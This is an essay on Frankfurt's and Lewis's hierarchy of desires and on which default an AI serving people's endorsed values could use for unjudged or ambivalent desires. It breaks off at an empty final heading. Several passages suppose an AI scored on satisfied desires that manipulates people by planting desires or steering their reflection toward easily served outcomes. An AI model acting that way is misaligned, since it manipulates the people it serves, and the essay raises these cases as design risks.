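# Missing and conflicting attitudes toward one's own desires: what an AI serving endorsed values could do about them

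## Desires about desires, and two ways they can fail to give an answer

People have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving, and a student who finds a subject dull may wish to find it interesting. Philosophers call the desire for the cigarette a first-order desire, because it is about something other than a desire. The wish to lose the craving is a second-order desire, because it is about a first-order one. A person endorses a desire by wanting to have it, and disowns it by wanting not to have it.

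The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because someone must decide what an AI that acts for people should aim at. An AI that served every desire would buy the smoker cigarettes. One alternative is a reflective-preference target, an objective made up of the desires that people endorse or would endorse on reflection. This target gives a clear answer for the smoker who disowns the craving, but it gives no answer when a person has formed no view of a desire or has conflicting views of it. The AI's developers need a rule for both cases, and their choice can change what the AI does.

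### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt introduced the vocabulary for desires about desires in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He wanted to know what separates persons from other creatures, and he did not think it was rationality. According to course notes from Pomona College, he allowed that some other animals have motives, make choices and even appear to deliberate. He thought only humans could form second-order desires.

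A person's will, in Frankfurt's usage, is the first-order desire that actually moves the person to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Many second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so as to understand it, but does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug. An AI that treated his wish for the craving as a reason to supply the drug would badly misunderstand him, so an AI that serves endorsed values has to look for the volition as well as the second-order desire. In most ordinary cases, a person who wants to have a desire also wants to act on it.

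Frankfurt then described three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to want it. When he takes it anyway, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. His will is not free by Frankfurt's definition, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he wants the craving to move him. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to want the drug. He may have conflicting first-order desires and may reason well about how to satisfy them, but he has no preference about which of them should move him to act. Frankfurt counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

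The willing addict endorses his craving, the unwilling addict disowns it, and the wanton addict does neither. But the wanton addict need not be a wanton in everything. *Frankfurt's Theory*, another set of teaching notes, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, places the failure in his addiction, where he forms no second-order volition for either the desire to take the drug or the desire to abstain. He might still have firm views about his temper or his ambition. An AI serving ordinary adults would mostly meet people who lack second-order volitions about only some of their desires.

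### Lewis's theory of value

Frankfurt wanted to explain freedom, but setting a target for an AI requires an account of what is worth bringing about for a person. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, point out that philosophers have used the hierarchy of desires for both purposes, and that Frankfurt himself later argued against using it to explain what valuing is. David Lewis used it that way in a 1989 paper.

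*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, reprinted) starts from the schema that a thing of the right category is a value exactly when we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. To fill in the schema, Lewis had to specify what attitude valuing is, which category of things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or in some weaker way.

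*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) reports three of Lewis's answers that bear on an AI's target. First, to value something is to desire to desire it. Second, the ideal conditions are conditions of imaginative acquaintance: roughly, the person pictures, fully and vividly, what it would be like for the thing to come about. Third, "we" can be a large group or a small one, depending on how widely people share the dispositions. At its smallest, the group is one speaker, who speaks only for himself when he calls something valuable. This is the case that matters for gaps inside one person's attitudes.

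The definition of valuing suggests why it belongs at the second order and not the third or fourth. If valuing prayer is desiring to desire to pray, then a third-order desire is a desire to value prayer. Suppose a lapsed believer has no desire to pray and doesn't want that desire back, but is sorry about this and wishes he did want it back. He wants to value prayer but does not value it. On this reading, a third-order desire is about which values to have, while second-order desires still determine the person's actual values.

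Someone might want an AI to aim at values in this sense for three reasons. First, Lewis described his theory as one that "reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology", so the AI would need evidence about people but not a separate moral theory. Second, Lewis denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true. A person can be wrong about what they would want to want after imagining it properly, and an AI could in principle help correct the mistake. Third, the theory links value to motivation. As Nolan explains it, people who do not desire what is good will at least want to desire it, which gives them some reason of their own to welcome an AI that pursues it. Nolan adds that the ideal conditions make this link less direct, since people's actual second-order desires may differ from the ones they would have after full acquaintance.

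Such a target would also be useful for people who aren't addicts. *stanovich on cev*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich in connection with one proposal for an AI's goals, describes someone who recoils at the sight of a disfigured person after a lifetime of dedication to inclusion. The reaction doesn't come from weakness of will, but the person wishes they had a different one, and an AI that tracked only the reaction would serve them poorly.

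It is unclear what the AI should do with a desire that the person has not clearly endorsed or disowned. Let D(A) stand for "the person desires A". To endorse that desire is to want to have it, D(D(A)), and to disown it is to want not to have it, D(not-D(A)). Each of these second-order desires can be present or absent regardless of the other. A person with only the first clearly endorses the desire, and a person with only the second clearly disowns it. The unclear cases are those in which the person has neither or both.

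Lewis's schema still classifies A as a value or not in these cases, which can make the gap hard to notice. If a person would not be disposed to desire to desire A, then A is not a value for that person. But "not a value" covers both the drug that an addict hates wanting and something the addict has never thought about. An AI that gives no weight to anything that is not a value already follows a rule for missing attitudes, perhaps without its designers intending it. Where a person has conflicting second-order desires about A, the schema counts A as a value because of D(D(A)) alone and has no term for the opposing desire.

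### When the attitude is missing

Suppose a violinist wants her colleagues to admire her. She may never have asked herself whether she wants to have this desire, in which case her attitude toward it is missing.

Her situation is different if she has thought about whether she wants to have the desire and concluded that she does not mind either way. Her neutrality is then a judgement, and an AI would learn nothing more by asking her again. The AI would not have to guess her attitude, but it would still need a rule for desires people are neutral about, because someone who does not mind wanting admiration still wants it.

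Or she may have decided years ago that she would like to be rid of the desire, and told nobody. In that case she has an attitude, but the AI doesn't know what it is. The AI can be right or wrong about it, and ordinary evidence, such as her diary, her past choices, or her answer to a direct question, can help it find out. The AI would be wrong to treat her attitude as missing, because if it then fell back on her first-order desire, it would be working against a view she already holds.

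Finally, a friend's remark may have started her wondering last week, and she may reach a view by the end of the month. Her attitude has not formed yet, so the AI has nothing to discover, but it can wait. It also has reason to raise the subject carefully, because a leading question at this stage could help produce the answer.

Descriptions of Frankfurt's wanton tend to conflate two of these. The Pomona notes describe an addict who never considers the question. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a wanton as someone who "doesn't care" which desires move them. A person may not care because the question never came up, or may consider it and then not care, and only the first case is a missing attitude.

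How often people lack an attitude toward a desire also depends on what counts as an attitude. Sayre-McCord and Smith set out two rivals to Frankfurt's account. Gary Watson held that the higher-order state must reflect the person's judgements of what is worth doing. Michael Bratman proposed a higher-order intention or policy of treating the desire as providing a reason. The violinist might have no second-order desire about her desire for admiration, yet follow a settled policy of ignoring it when she chooses concerts. On Bratman's account she has taken a stand, but on Lewis's she has done so only if she also wants not to have the desire.

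Lewis's theory is about dispositions, so what counts is the attitude the violinist would have under ideal conditions, whatever she has now. Suppose she has never thought about her wish for admiration, but would want to be free of it once she had vividly imagined life with it and life without it. Her attitude is then missing only at present, and there is a fact for the AI to predict or for her to find out. If imagining both lives fully would leave her with no second-order desire either way, the attitude is missing even under ideal conditions, and no prediction or questioning will recover it. Designers who hope that better models of people will close every gap are assuming that such cases are rare, which the theory does not imply. Someone may also disown a desire today that they would endorse after imagining it properly, and on Lewis's theory the attitude they would then have is the one that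 counts.

### When attitudes conflict

The violinist may also have thought a great deal about her desire for admiration. She wants to keep it because it makes her practise, but she also wants to lose it because it makes her miserable after a bad review. A person with such opposed second-order desires about the same first-order desire is ambivalent. People can also be ambivalent about which of two desires should win. Someone might want ambition to prevail over a love of leisure and also want the reverse. Frankfurt discussed such divided people in his later work on wholeheartedness.

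Second-order and third-order desires can also conflict. A man whose upbringing taught him to despise idleness may want to rest, want not to want it, and wish he could shake off that scruple. Sayre-McCord and Smith explain that Frankfurt came to require that a second-order desire not be rejected by any higher-order desire. By that test, the man's scruple has no authority over his desire to rest, so an AI that followed Frankfurt would stop treating rest as something he disowns. An AI that followed Lewis's definition would still not treat rest as one of his values, because he has no desire to desire it and only wishes he valued it.

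Appealing to higher-order desires also raises the question of where to stop. In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires, and so deciding that no further question remains. It is doubtful that this is enough, because the person could be wrong that no question remains. Sayre-McCord and Smith note a related worry that a higher-order desire might be arbitrary, or have little to do with the person's values, even if no desire of a still higher order conflicts with it.

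The unwilling addict's conflict between a first-order desire and a second-order one leaves no gap for a reflective-preference target, though it may look like the most serious conflict of all. The addict disowns the craving, so the craving does not count, which is the answer the target is designed to produce. One can still think that answer wrong. Sayre-McCord and Smith argue that an alcoholic's desire to drink can be a central part of who she is even though she sincerely wants it not to move her, and that she could not honestly deny this. Their argument is a reason to doubt that disowned desires are foreign to the person. Whether those desires should steer an AI is a separate question, and Sayre-McCord and Smith themselves distinguish the desires a person actually has as her own from the ones she should have if she is to be free.

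### Six defaults

A default is a rule for what the AI does when the person's attitudes leave a gap. There are six main candidates:

- Exclusion: a desire counts only if the person endorses it.
- First-order fallback: a desire counts unless the person disowns it.
- Weighting: the AI gives opposed attitudes strengths and adds them up.
- Prediction: the AI estimates the attitude the person would form and uses that.
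- Deference: the AI asks the person, or leaves the choice to them.
- Indeterminacy: the AI treats the gap as having no answer, and acts only where every admissible ranking agrees, an admissible ranking being a complete ordering of outcomes compatible with all the attitudes the person has.

The first two are easiest to compare on a single desire of strength *s*. The table shows how much weight the AI gives that desire in its decision.

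| The person's attitude | Exclusion | First-order fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed | *s* | *s* |
| Disowned | 0 | 0 |
| Unjudged | 0 | *s* |

The two rules differ only in the last row, but that difference can change a decision. Suppose the violinist's desire for admiration has strength 3 and favours taking a showy solo engagement. On the same evening she could play chamber music with friends, which she wants with strength 2, a desire she endorses. If she endorses the desire for admiration, both rules favour the solo, 3 against 2. If she disowns it, both favour the chamber music. If she has never judged it, exclusion counts it as 0 and favours the chamber music, while first-order fallback counts it as 3 and favours the solo.

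Prediction can give the desire any weight between these. If the AI thinks she would endorse the desire with probability *p* and otherwise disown it, the expected weight is *p* times 3, so the solo wins only when *p* is above two thirds. In a cruder version, the AI acts on the likelier attitude, and *p* only has to be above one half, so the two versions give different answers when *p* is between one half and two thirds. Under indeterminacy, there are two admissible rankings, one with the desire at full strength and one with it at zero. They put different options first for the evening, so the AI does not choose. If the chamber music had strength 4, both rankings would put it first and the AI could go ahead.

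Exclusion is attractive because it never has an AI serve a desire the person would have been ashamed of. Its drawback is clearest with young children, whom Frankfurt counts as wantons because they have no second-order volitions. Under exclusion, an AI looking after a young child would find nothing in the child's desires to serve. First-order fallback avoids this problem, but if people judge only a small share of their desires, the AI would mostly serve whatever they happen to want. Whims are the natural test, and Donald Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* builds a theory around them.

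Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that a desire is a person's own when it is robust, whether or not the person wants to have it. A robust desire is one that would stay stable under new experience, information and reflection. A designer could take a middle course and count unjudged desires only when they are robust. That would go beyond what Sayre-McCord and Smith claim, since they think autonomy also requires some belief about what provides a reason.

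None of this applies straightforwardly to ambivalence. An ambivalent violinist both endorses and disowns her desire for admiration. First-order fallback gives the desire no weight because she disowns it, while exclusion, if read as counting every endorsed desire, gives it the full weight of 3. Exclusion is the stricter rule when attitudes are missing but the more permissive one here, which suggests that neither rule was designed to handle conflicting attitudes.

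Weighting is designed for conflicting attitudes, but it needs numbers, and it is not obvious which ones to use. Michael Smith argues that desires have too little structure to play the part of evaluative judgements, and in doing so he considers the view that valuing is desiring to desire. On that view, two strengths are available. The strength of the second-order desire could represent how certain the person is that the thing is valuable, and the strength of the first-order desire the person wants to have could represent how important it is. The violinist might want very much to have a mild desire for admiration, or want only faintly to have a strong one. Neither strength need match the actual strength of her desire, which is 3. Lewis's theory includes no rule for combining the two strengths, and as Nolan observes, Lewis declined in the 1989 paper to give any account of how to balance one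 value against another.

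## A whim nobody has judged

In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Donald Hubin imagines walking home through a rainstorm from a formal occasion. He has a whim to take off his shoes and socks, roll up his suit trousers and go stomping through the mud puddles. He has no competing desire, such as a desire to look serious and sober. Splashing in puddles is not one of his values, but it does not conflict with them. If he has never asked himself whether he wants to have such whims, his attitude toward this one is missing, and whether it counts depends on whether an AI uses exclusion or first-order fallback.

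Hubin's question is about reasons for acting. He takes a reason to be something that makes an action rationally advisable, meaning that someone who knew the facts would advise it as a way to the person's own ends. In another of his examples, Gil wants a woman's attention and orders a body-building course, wrongly believing that it will give him muscles. Gil has no reason to buy the course, because what he wants for its own sake is her attention, and the course will not get it for him. The theories Hubin compares therefore deal only with intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. An AI acting for someone is in much the same position as the well-informed adviser, so the comparison is useful for choosing a default.

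### Three theories of which desires give reasons

Hubin calls all three theories neo-Humean, after David Hume, because they trace people's reasons to their own desires and similar states. On the standard theory, every intrinsic desire gives a reason. On the value-based theory, only the person's values do. On the value-screened theory, values give reasons, and so do other desires that don't conflict with them. Hubin tests the theories on the puddles and on the unwilling addict's craving.

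| Theory | Splashing in the puddles | The unwilling addict's craving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | A reason | A reason, though others may outweigh it |
| Value-based | No reason | No reason |
| Value-screened | A reason | No reason |

Hubin favours the value-screened theory because he thinks the whim gives a reason to act and the craving does not. He admits that his view of the craving is "not obviously true", and he knows that some philosophers think reasons to act on whims are an embarrassment for neo-Humeans.

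Other examples besides puddles also count against the value-based theory. The desire that comes with the smell of freshly baked brownies is not usually a value. Hubin also mentions his brother-in-law, who has set himself the goal of golfing in all fifty states and in every Illinois county. That project is too big to call a whim, but it need not derive from anything he values. A theory that counts only values would leave out all of these desires, so an AI built on it would have little to say about how most people spend their free time.

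A defender of the value-based theory might answer that the man in the rain values acting on whims, or values the *joie de vivre* it brings, so his whim to splash in the puddles counts after all. A defender of exclusion could similarly say that people endorse acting on harmless whims in general, and so have endorsed this one without considering it. Hubin replies that this is "one thought too many" at best. The whim seems to give the man a reason by itself, not because splashing would promote some more serious aim.

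His reply is about what explains the reason, so an AI could still treat a general endorsement as good evidence. If someone has said that they like to be spontaneous, even a strict AI could let them splash. But many people have no view about whims in general. For them, the defender of exclusion has only replaced a missing attitude toward one whim with a missing attitude toward whims as a class.

### Screening out and outweighing

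A defender of the standard theory could try to handle the addict without any screen, by saying that the craving gives her a reason to take the drug but that her other reasons are stronger. Hubin accepts this treatment of many odd desires. He compares a person's reasons to the propellers of a speedboat, with a powerful one driving it forward and a feeble one pushing against it. A passenger could not tell from the ride whether the feeble one was there.

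An addict's craving can be stronger than the values it conflicts with. Suppose that her craving has strength 10 tonight and that the values she would offend by taking the drug add up to 7. If values can only outweigh a desire, the craving wins and the adviser has to recommend the drug. To avoid that, the standard theory would need some reason to cap the craving's strength. If values screen out the desires they oppose, the craving counts for 0 however strong it becomes, and her values win 7 to 0. The two methods also differ when the addict's other reasons are evenly balanced, because a desire that is only outweighed can still break a tie.

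Screening is practical for an AI because nobody has to measure the craving, but it makes mistakes more harmful. An AI that underestimates a desire by a fifth will usually still act sensibly, but one that wrongly decides a desire conflicts with someone's values will disregard it entirely. That error will be largest for the desires the person feels most strongly.

The addict may also not be a fair test of screening. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. People tend to think that this aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it. In a third case, she feels drawn to one undergraduate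 subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another, and neither choice is obviously better. Most people think that the unreflective pull is more truly hers. Knobe concludes that people regard the craving as foreign because heroin is bad, not because Sandra rejects it.

These findings weaken Hubin's motivation for the screen, because he introduces the problem through desires that seem not to reflect "our true self", although his theory is about reasons and the findings are about how people think of a true self. They also suggest a case in which screening out disowned desires would be a bad mistake. An AI that gave no weight to disowned desires would ignore the second Sandra's aversion to heroin but still count her wish to fit in. Exclusion and first-order fallback both have this defect, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

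### From values to second-order desires

Hubin does not think that values are simply second-order desires, but he gives no full account of them. He works with a rough notion on which values tend to last, stay stable on reflection, and explain many of a person's other desires. If endorsement replaces values in his scheme, the value-based theory becomes exclusion and the value-screened theory becomes first-order fallback, though the new versions do not always give the same answers as the old ones.

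A father values treating his children equally and has never noticed how much he wants to favour the youngest. On the value-screened theory, this desire gives him no reason to favour her, because doing so conflicts with what he values, whether or not he has noticed. Under first-order fallback, the desire counts in full, because he has not disowned it. The reverse can also happen. A woman who wants to be rid of her taste for brownies, just because it distracts her in the afternoons, has disowned it, so first-order fallback ignores it. The value-screened theory would still count it if it doesn't conflict with anything deep enough to be called a value. If she were glad of the taste, exclusion would count it, but the value-based theory would not.

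The father's case is more worrying for an AI, since people often don't notice their own partialities. A designer could fix first-order fallback by adding Hubin's screen, so that an unjudged desire counts unless it conflicts with something the person values. The AI would then have to decide what a conflict is. Some cases are easy, but Hubin concedes that he has only suggested answers for two kinds of conflict, using examples, and that there are many other kinds.

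Hubin also leaves open how to treat a desire that one value forbids and another requires. Suppose a woman values both loyalty and honesty, and wants to cover for a friend who has missed a shift. Loyalty requires this, but honesty forbids it. Taken literally, the screen removes her desire because it conflicts with honesty. But Hubin's formula applies the same test to values as to other desires, so her loyalty and honesty would also screen each other out. She would then have no reason either to cover for her friend or to tell the truth, which is hard to believe of someone who feels strongly pulled both ways. The obvious fix is to let values outweigh one another while they screen everything else, but then the theory needs a way to compare their strengths, and Hubin writes that he has not even hinted at a solution.

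### Infants and animals

Newborn babies have no second-order desires, and neither, as far as anyone knows, do most animals, so under exclusion nothing they want counts. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, makes the same objection to a theory of well-being on which people benefit only from getting things they want to want. He argues that it excludes too much, since people who never consider their desires do not all have worthless lives, and neither do animals or people whose mental disabilities rule out higher-order attitudes.

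Hubin holds that for creatures with only desires, every desire gives a reason. This follows from the same formula that excludes the addict's craving. In his view, autonomous agents have to be able to give some of their own desires no weight when they deliberate, so people need values that screen those desires out. A creature without values has nothing to screen with, so all of its desires count. First-order fallback gives the same result for the same reason, since an infant disowns none of its desires.

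A defender of exclusion can try to make an exception for beings that cannot form the relevant attitude. *In defence of welfare subjectivism* (Davies 2020) proposes such a rule for well-being, which depends on people's judgements of what is good or bad for them, or on their desires if they are incapable of such judgements. *Welfare Subjectivism, Sophistication, and Procedural Perfectionism* (Ishida 2024) offers a more general version, in which the attitude that counts is the most sophisticated kind a being can have, meaning the kind that demands the most cognitive capacity. A newborn's pleasure therefore counts toward its well-being, but an adult's does not, because an adult is capable of something like considered satisfaction with a whole life.

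Rules of this kind face a problem when a being gains a capacity. Ishida takes up an objection from Lin (2017), whose *Against Welfare Subjectivism* uses newborns to test theories of well-being. Suppose a being has a great deal of pleasure, and pleasure is what counts for it. It then gains the capacity for beliefs about value, while its pleasures stay the same. If only those beliefs now count, and the being has not yet formed any, its well-being immediately drops to zero. Ishida accepts something close to this. He imagines Charlie, a man with a profound cognitive impairment for whom a slice of cake is good because it pleases him. After an enhancement raises Charlie to ordinary adult capacity, his well-being no longer depends on the cake but on things like his relationship or his academic work.

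Ishida is more comfortable with a softer version in which less sophisticated attitudes still count, but for less. If each step down in sophistication halves the weight, a pleasure of strength 4 counts for 4 while it is the most sophisticated attitude Charlie can form, and for 2 once he can form an attitude one step above it. This drop is smaller, but it still results only from Charlie gaining a new ability.

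The same thing would happen if an AI looking after a growing child used exclusion with an exception for infants. It would serve all of the child's desires until she became able to have desires about them, and would then stop serving every one she had not yet endorsed. First-order fallback avoids this jump because the child's unjudged desires count both before and after she can reflect, and the AI stops serving only those she comes to disown. This is a better argument for fallback than the puddle example, because it does not depend on intuitions about whims.

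First-order fallback can still look reckless here, since toddlers want to swallow batteries. The desire gives the AI a reason to help, but the AI should not act on it, and because the toddler has no values to screen it out, other desires have to outweigh it. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses a similar case, in which a thirsty person wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Quenching the thirst is good for the person in itself but bad all things considered, because the illness will frustrate many later desires. An AI could reason the same way about the battery if it counts desires the toddler does not have yet. First-order fallback is a rule about unjudged desires and does not specify whether to count future ones, so a designer would have to add a rule for that.

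### What silence may hide

The hardest objection to first-order fallback is that people can fail to disown a desire without approving of it. They may act on it out of habit, like someone who picks up a phone in every spare minute and no longer notices. Someone else may have planted the desire in them. Or they may never have considered whether they want to have it, as with the wanton addict, whose craving first-order fallback would count in full.

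The objection is a good answer to the claim that silence is evidence of approval, but Fallback can be defended without that claim. One could say instead, as Hubin says of the puddles, that a desire gives a reason by itself unless something defeats it. We would then need to ask whether the whim is really a desire and whether it is worth counting, rather than interpret the silence.

People standing at the edge of a cliff sometimes imagine stepping off, with fascination rather than horror. Hubin suggests that at least some of these whims are not desires. A person can toy with the idea of wanting something, just as they can entertain a thought without believing it. An AI should be slow to infer a desire from an idle remark or a single search, because there may be no desire to act on.

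Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives a test that deals with much of the worry about habit. He distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it. He argues that only desires that involve genuine attraction affect how well a person's life goes. His clearest example comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees to be off. The man has no interest in the radios or in hearing them. Turning them on does him no good, even though he wants to do it in the behavioural sense. The man in the rain is different because the puddles appeal to him.

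If an AI counted an unjudged desire only when the person was genuinely attracted to its object, it could disregard many empty habits. But attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire. Choices reveal behavioural desires fairly well, but Heathwood notes that these can differ from what attracts people. An AI that learned only from what people click on or buy could not tell a whim that attracts them from an empty habit. It would need other signs, such as whether people look forward to the thing and enjoy it when it comes.

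Heathwood's theory cannot replace first-order fallback outright, because it also counts desires that people disown. He describes a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes he badly wants. Although the smoker keeps his resolution throughout, Heathwood considers it a bad month for him, because smoking appeals to him and abstaining does not. This judgment covers only that month, and Heathwood agrees that quitting may benefit him greatly later. An AI that served endorsed values would still help the smoker get through the month without smoking. The two approaches overlap on desires the person has not judged, because there is no endorsement or rejection to conflict with the attraction.

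Manipulation is harder to deal with. In his earlier paper, Heathwood imagines watching infomercials late at night until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. He says such a desire often vanishes when the product arrives, and then getting it does the buyer no good, because a desire is satisfied only if it lasts until its object comes. Sometimes the buyer can't afford the purchase, and it is bad for him overall. But if he can afford it and stays pleased with it, he is better off, and the way the desire arose does not make it defective. Heathwood can make sense of calling such a desire inauthentic only if that means it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

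This seems right about haircuts, but it is less convincing about manipulation that changes most of what a person wants, since few conflicting desires would be left to count against the planted one. Heathwood's later survey lists brainwashing among the objections to desire theories, along with cases where people adapt by learning to want only what they can get. But a designer cannot disqualify every desire that circumstances have shaped because, as Ishida points out, our innocuous desires and life plans are probably at least partly adaptive too.

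An AI complicates the matter because it may itself shape the desires it serves. Derek Parfit imagined a benefactor who injects you with an addictive drug and supplies it free for life, so that each morning you have a strong desire and satisfy it at once. Heathwood answers that if the drug holds no appeal for you, you gain nothing. If it does appeal to you and has no bad effects, the benefactor has in effect introduced you to a new food or hobby, and you are better off even if you wish you were not addicted. Even if that answer is right, it would be dangerous to build into a system that scored itself on how many counted desires it satisfied, because such a system could do well by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy and then supplying what they want.

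First-order fallback would make this worse in one respect, because the system could only lose by encouraging reflection. An unjudged desire of strength *s* already counts for *s*, and if the person thinks about it, it will either stay at *s* or fall to 0. Exclusion creates the opposite incentive. The desire starts at 0 and can only rise, so the system gains by coaxing people into endorsing their desires. A designer could reduce both problems by refusing to count any desire that the system helped to create, unless the person endorsed it before the system had a stake in the answer. This rule would be hard to enforce, but it would allow fallback for desires people already had without rewarding the system for planting new ones.

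That leaves the desires that nobody planted and that the person has never thought about. The AI could try to work out what the person would think after vividly imagining the facts, which is close to Lewis's condition for discovering what someone values. Hubin has a counterexample to theories that correct desires in this way. A woman loves the taste of tripe. If she were vividly aware of where it comes from, she would lose the desire and want never to eat tripe again, purely out of squeamishness and not on principle. Hubin thinks her present desire still gives her a reason to eat it. Imagining the facts would change her reactions without showing her that she was wrong about anything. Even if it also made her want to lose her taste for tripe, it is hard to see why an AI should treat that as her verdict and not serve it to her.

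But whims about tripe and puddles are easy to satisfy. Hubin counts a whim as innocent only if it doesn't conflict with the person's values and can be satisfied with relatively little sacrifice, and he allows that one might plausibly deny that whims that demand more give any reason at all. His example therefore gives little support to acting on a desire to resign from a job or sell a house when the person hasn't judged that desire. An AI that noticed such a desire would do better to ask about it first, since the person can still resign next week but may not be able to get the job back after resigning.

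## A person divided over which desire to have

An architect wants ambition to rule her life. She picks friends who will keep her ambitious, and if she goes a month without caring about prizes, she worries and enters a competition. She also wants to be free of ambition. She envies her sister, who can finish a day's work and forget it, and she has twice gone on a retreat hoping to come back less driven. Now her firm has offered her a partnership that would take most of her weekends. An AI that runs her diary needs some basis for deciding whether to make those weekends available for work or keep them free.

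The architect wants ambition to move her and also wants it not to, so the AI can't settle the matter by checking whether she endorses her ambition. Her conflict is different from merely wanting both the partnership and the free weekends. Most people want things they can't have together, often without objecting to either desire. She also differs from the unwilling addict, who is simply against his craving.

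### Frankfurt on the divided will

*In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, brings together Frankfurt's later writing on such people. On his account, someone identifies with a desire when they approve of it, want it not to fade, and want it to move them to act. A desire they don't identify with, such as a reluctant smoker's craving, is external to them. An ambivalent person identifies with inconsistent desires, and so is on both sides of the struggle between them. Frankfurt called this "a disease of the will".

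Frankfurt sometimes wrote that an ambivalent person does not know what he really wants. Feldman and Hazlett find this misleading, because on Frankfurt's own view there is no fact about what such a person really wants. If the architect had a settled will that she had failed to notice, an AI with a good enough model of her might detect it. If she has none, more evidence will only reveal more of both sides of her ambivalence. The AI might still predict which side she will settle on, but it would be predicting a change in her will rather than finding out what she wants now.

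Frankfurt's remedy is wholeheartedness, which means identifying with one side and not the other. Suppose the architect sides entirely with her desire to be free of ambition. She may still feel ambitious, and may even keep working on Sundays, because wholeheartedness guarantees neither inner peace nor self-control. But her ambition would now be external to her, like the smoker's craving, and under a reflective-preference target, the AI should protect her weekends.

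People cannot become wholehearted just by deciding to. Frankfurt compared deciding to care about something with deciding to quit smoking, which isn't enough to make anyone quit. An AI should therefore be slow to treat a person's resolution as the end of her conflict. It would be better evidence that the conflict had ended if, for example, she stopped entering competitions as a way to keep her ambition alive.

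### Why a higher-order desire should count for more

It is unclear why the architect's attitude toward her ambition should have any authority over it. Gary Watson raised this objection against Frankfurt in 1975. A second-order desire is one more desire, and a person could be as thoughtless about it as the wanton addict is about his craving. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, then that desire's authority needs explaining too, and so on without end. The architect can run into this problem when a friend asks whether she approves of her wish to be free of ambition. She may say that the wish is only tiredness, and then wonder whether her ambition made her say so.

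The philosopher Greenspan reads wholeheartedness as primarily Frankfurt's way of stopping this series. In a 1987 essay, Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum. They could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they are confident that another check would give the same result. Likewise, someone can commit to a desire without reservation, expecting that no further reflection would change their mind, and this settles the matter at every higher level at once. In later work, Frankfurt required only that the person be satisfied with the desire, in the sense of having no resistance to it.

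This explains how a person can stop without being arbitrary, but the comparison with arithmetic makes the result look more reliable than it is. A sum has a correct answer, and checking repeatedly is a good way to find it. Confidence about one's ambition might come from reflection, but it might also come from exhaustion or from spending all one's time with other architects. Someone can also stop resisting a desire because they have given up.

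Even if the reply succeeds, it helps only people who have reached a stopping point. For Frankfurt, a desire has authority because the person stands behind it without reservation, and the architect has reservations about both of hers. An AI that looked for a third-order desire to break the tie would misread Frankfurt, since a desire does not gain authority merely by being of a higher order.

### When it may be better to stay divided

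Feldman and Hazlett deny that people should generally aim to be wholehearted. They interpret the ideal as a claim that being wholehearted promotes well-being more reliably than being ambivalent does. Refuting this claim would take a recognisable pattern of cases in which ambivalence is better, rather than a few freak cases. They compare this to driving. Keeping to the right is safer on most of the world's roads, but driving in Britain is not an exceptional circumstance, and keeping to the left is reliably safer there.

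They find such a pattern in romance. Sergio has been going out with David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, and like the same bad television from the 1980s. But David groans when Sergio starts analysing the sexual politics of *Magnum, P.I.* Sergio suspects that his attraction is superficial, then suspects that he is being a snob. Suppose that he would leave if he were wholehearted, that David is his only prospect, and that he would be miserably lonely on his own. Then he is better off ambivalent, and his situation is not unusual.

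The example assumes that a wholehearted Sergio would leave. He might instead come to love David without reservation and stay. The relationship does him good, and his ambivalence helps only because it lets him remain in it. Still, the example raises a problem for an AI that tries to resolve people's conflicts. If the AI can't predict how Sergio would resolve his ambivalence, it may lead him to give up something he needs. If it can predict this, and encourages him to think the matter through only when it favors the likely result, it is choosing his attitudes for him.

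Frankfurt also conceded that in some circumstances it is "only reasonable" for a person to be drawn in several directions at once. The architect may be in such circumstances, since her work and her weekends both matter and she does not yet know whether the partnership will be bearable or whether she will want children. If she suppressed one side now, she might be slower to change course later.

The kind of division she has also matters. Feldman and Hazlett list several situations that the statement "part of Sergio loves David and part of him does not" might describe, and an AI would need to treat them differently. His feelings may alternate, so that he would answer differently on Monday and Friday, and the AI should not treat the latest answer as final. Or he may love David in some respects and not in others. If the architect is like this, a more precise question could remove much of the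 conflict, because she might endorse her ambition to design good buildings and disown her ambition to outdo a former classmate. Sergio may also love David only mildly, with nothing in him opposed to it, in which case the AI is dealing with a weak desire and not a conflict. Finally, it may be indeterminate whether he loves David at all, and this is the only case in which the AI could learn nothing more by asking better questions or observing him for longer.

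A developer should also consider what the AI is rewarded for. Suppose it cannot act on the architect's ambition while she is divided, and its score depends on how much it gets done for her. It then scores higher if she settles on either side, and highest if she settles on the side that is easier to serve. Diary software can fill a weekend with work much more easily than it can make someone content with a free weekend. If she asks for help in deciding, the AI can set out what she has said on each side, including what she said in other moods, but its score should not depend on whether she then decides.

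### Whether the conflict is really about desires

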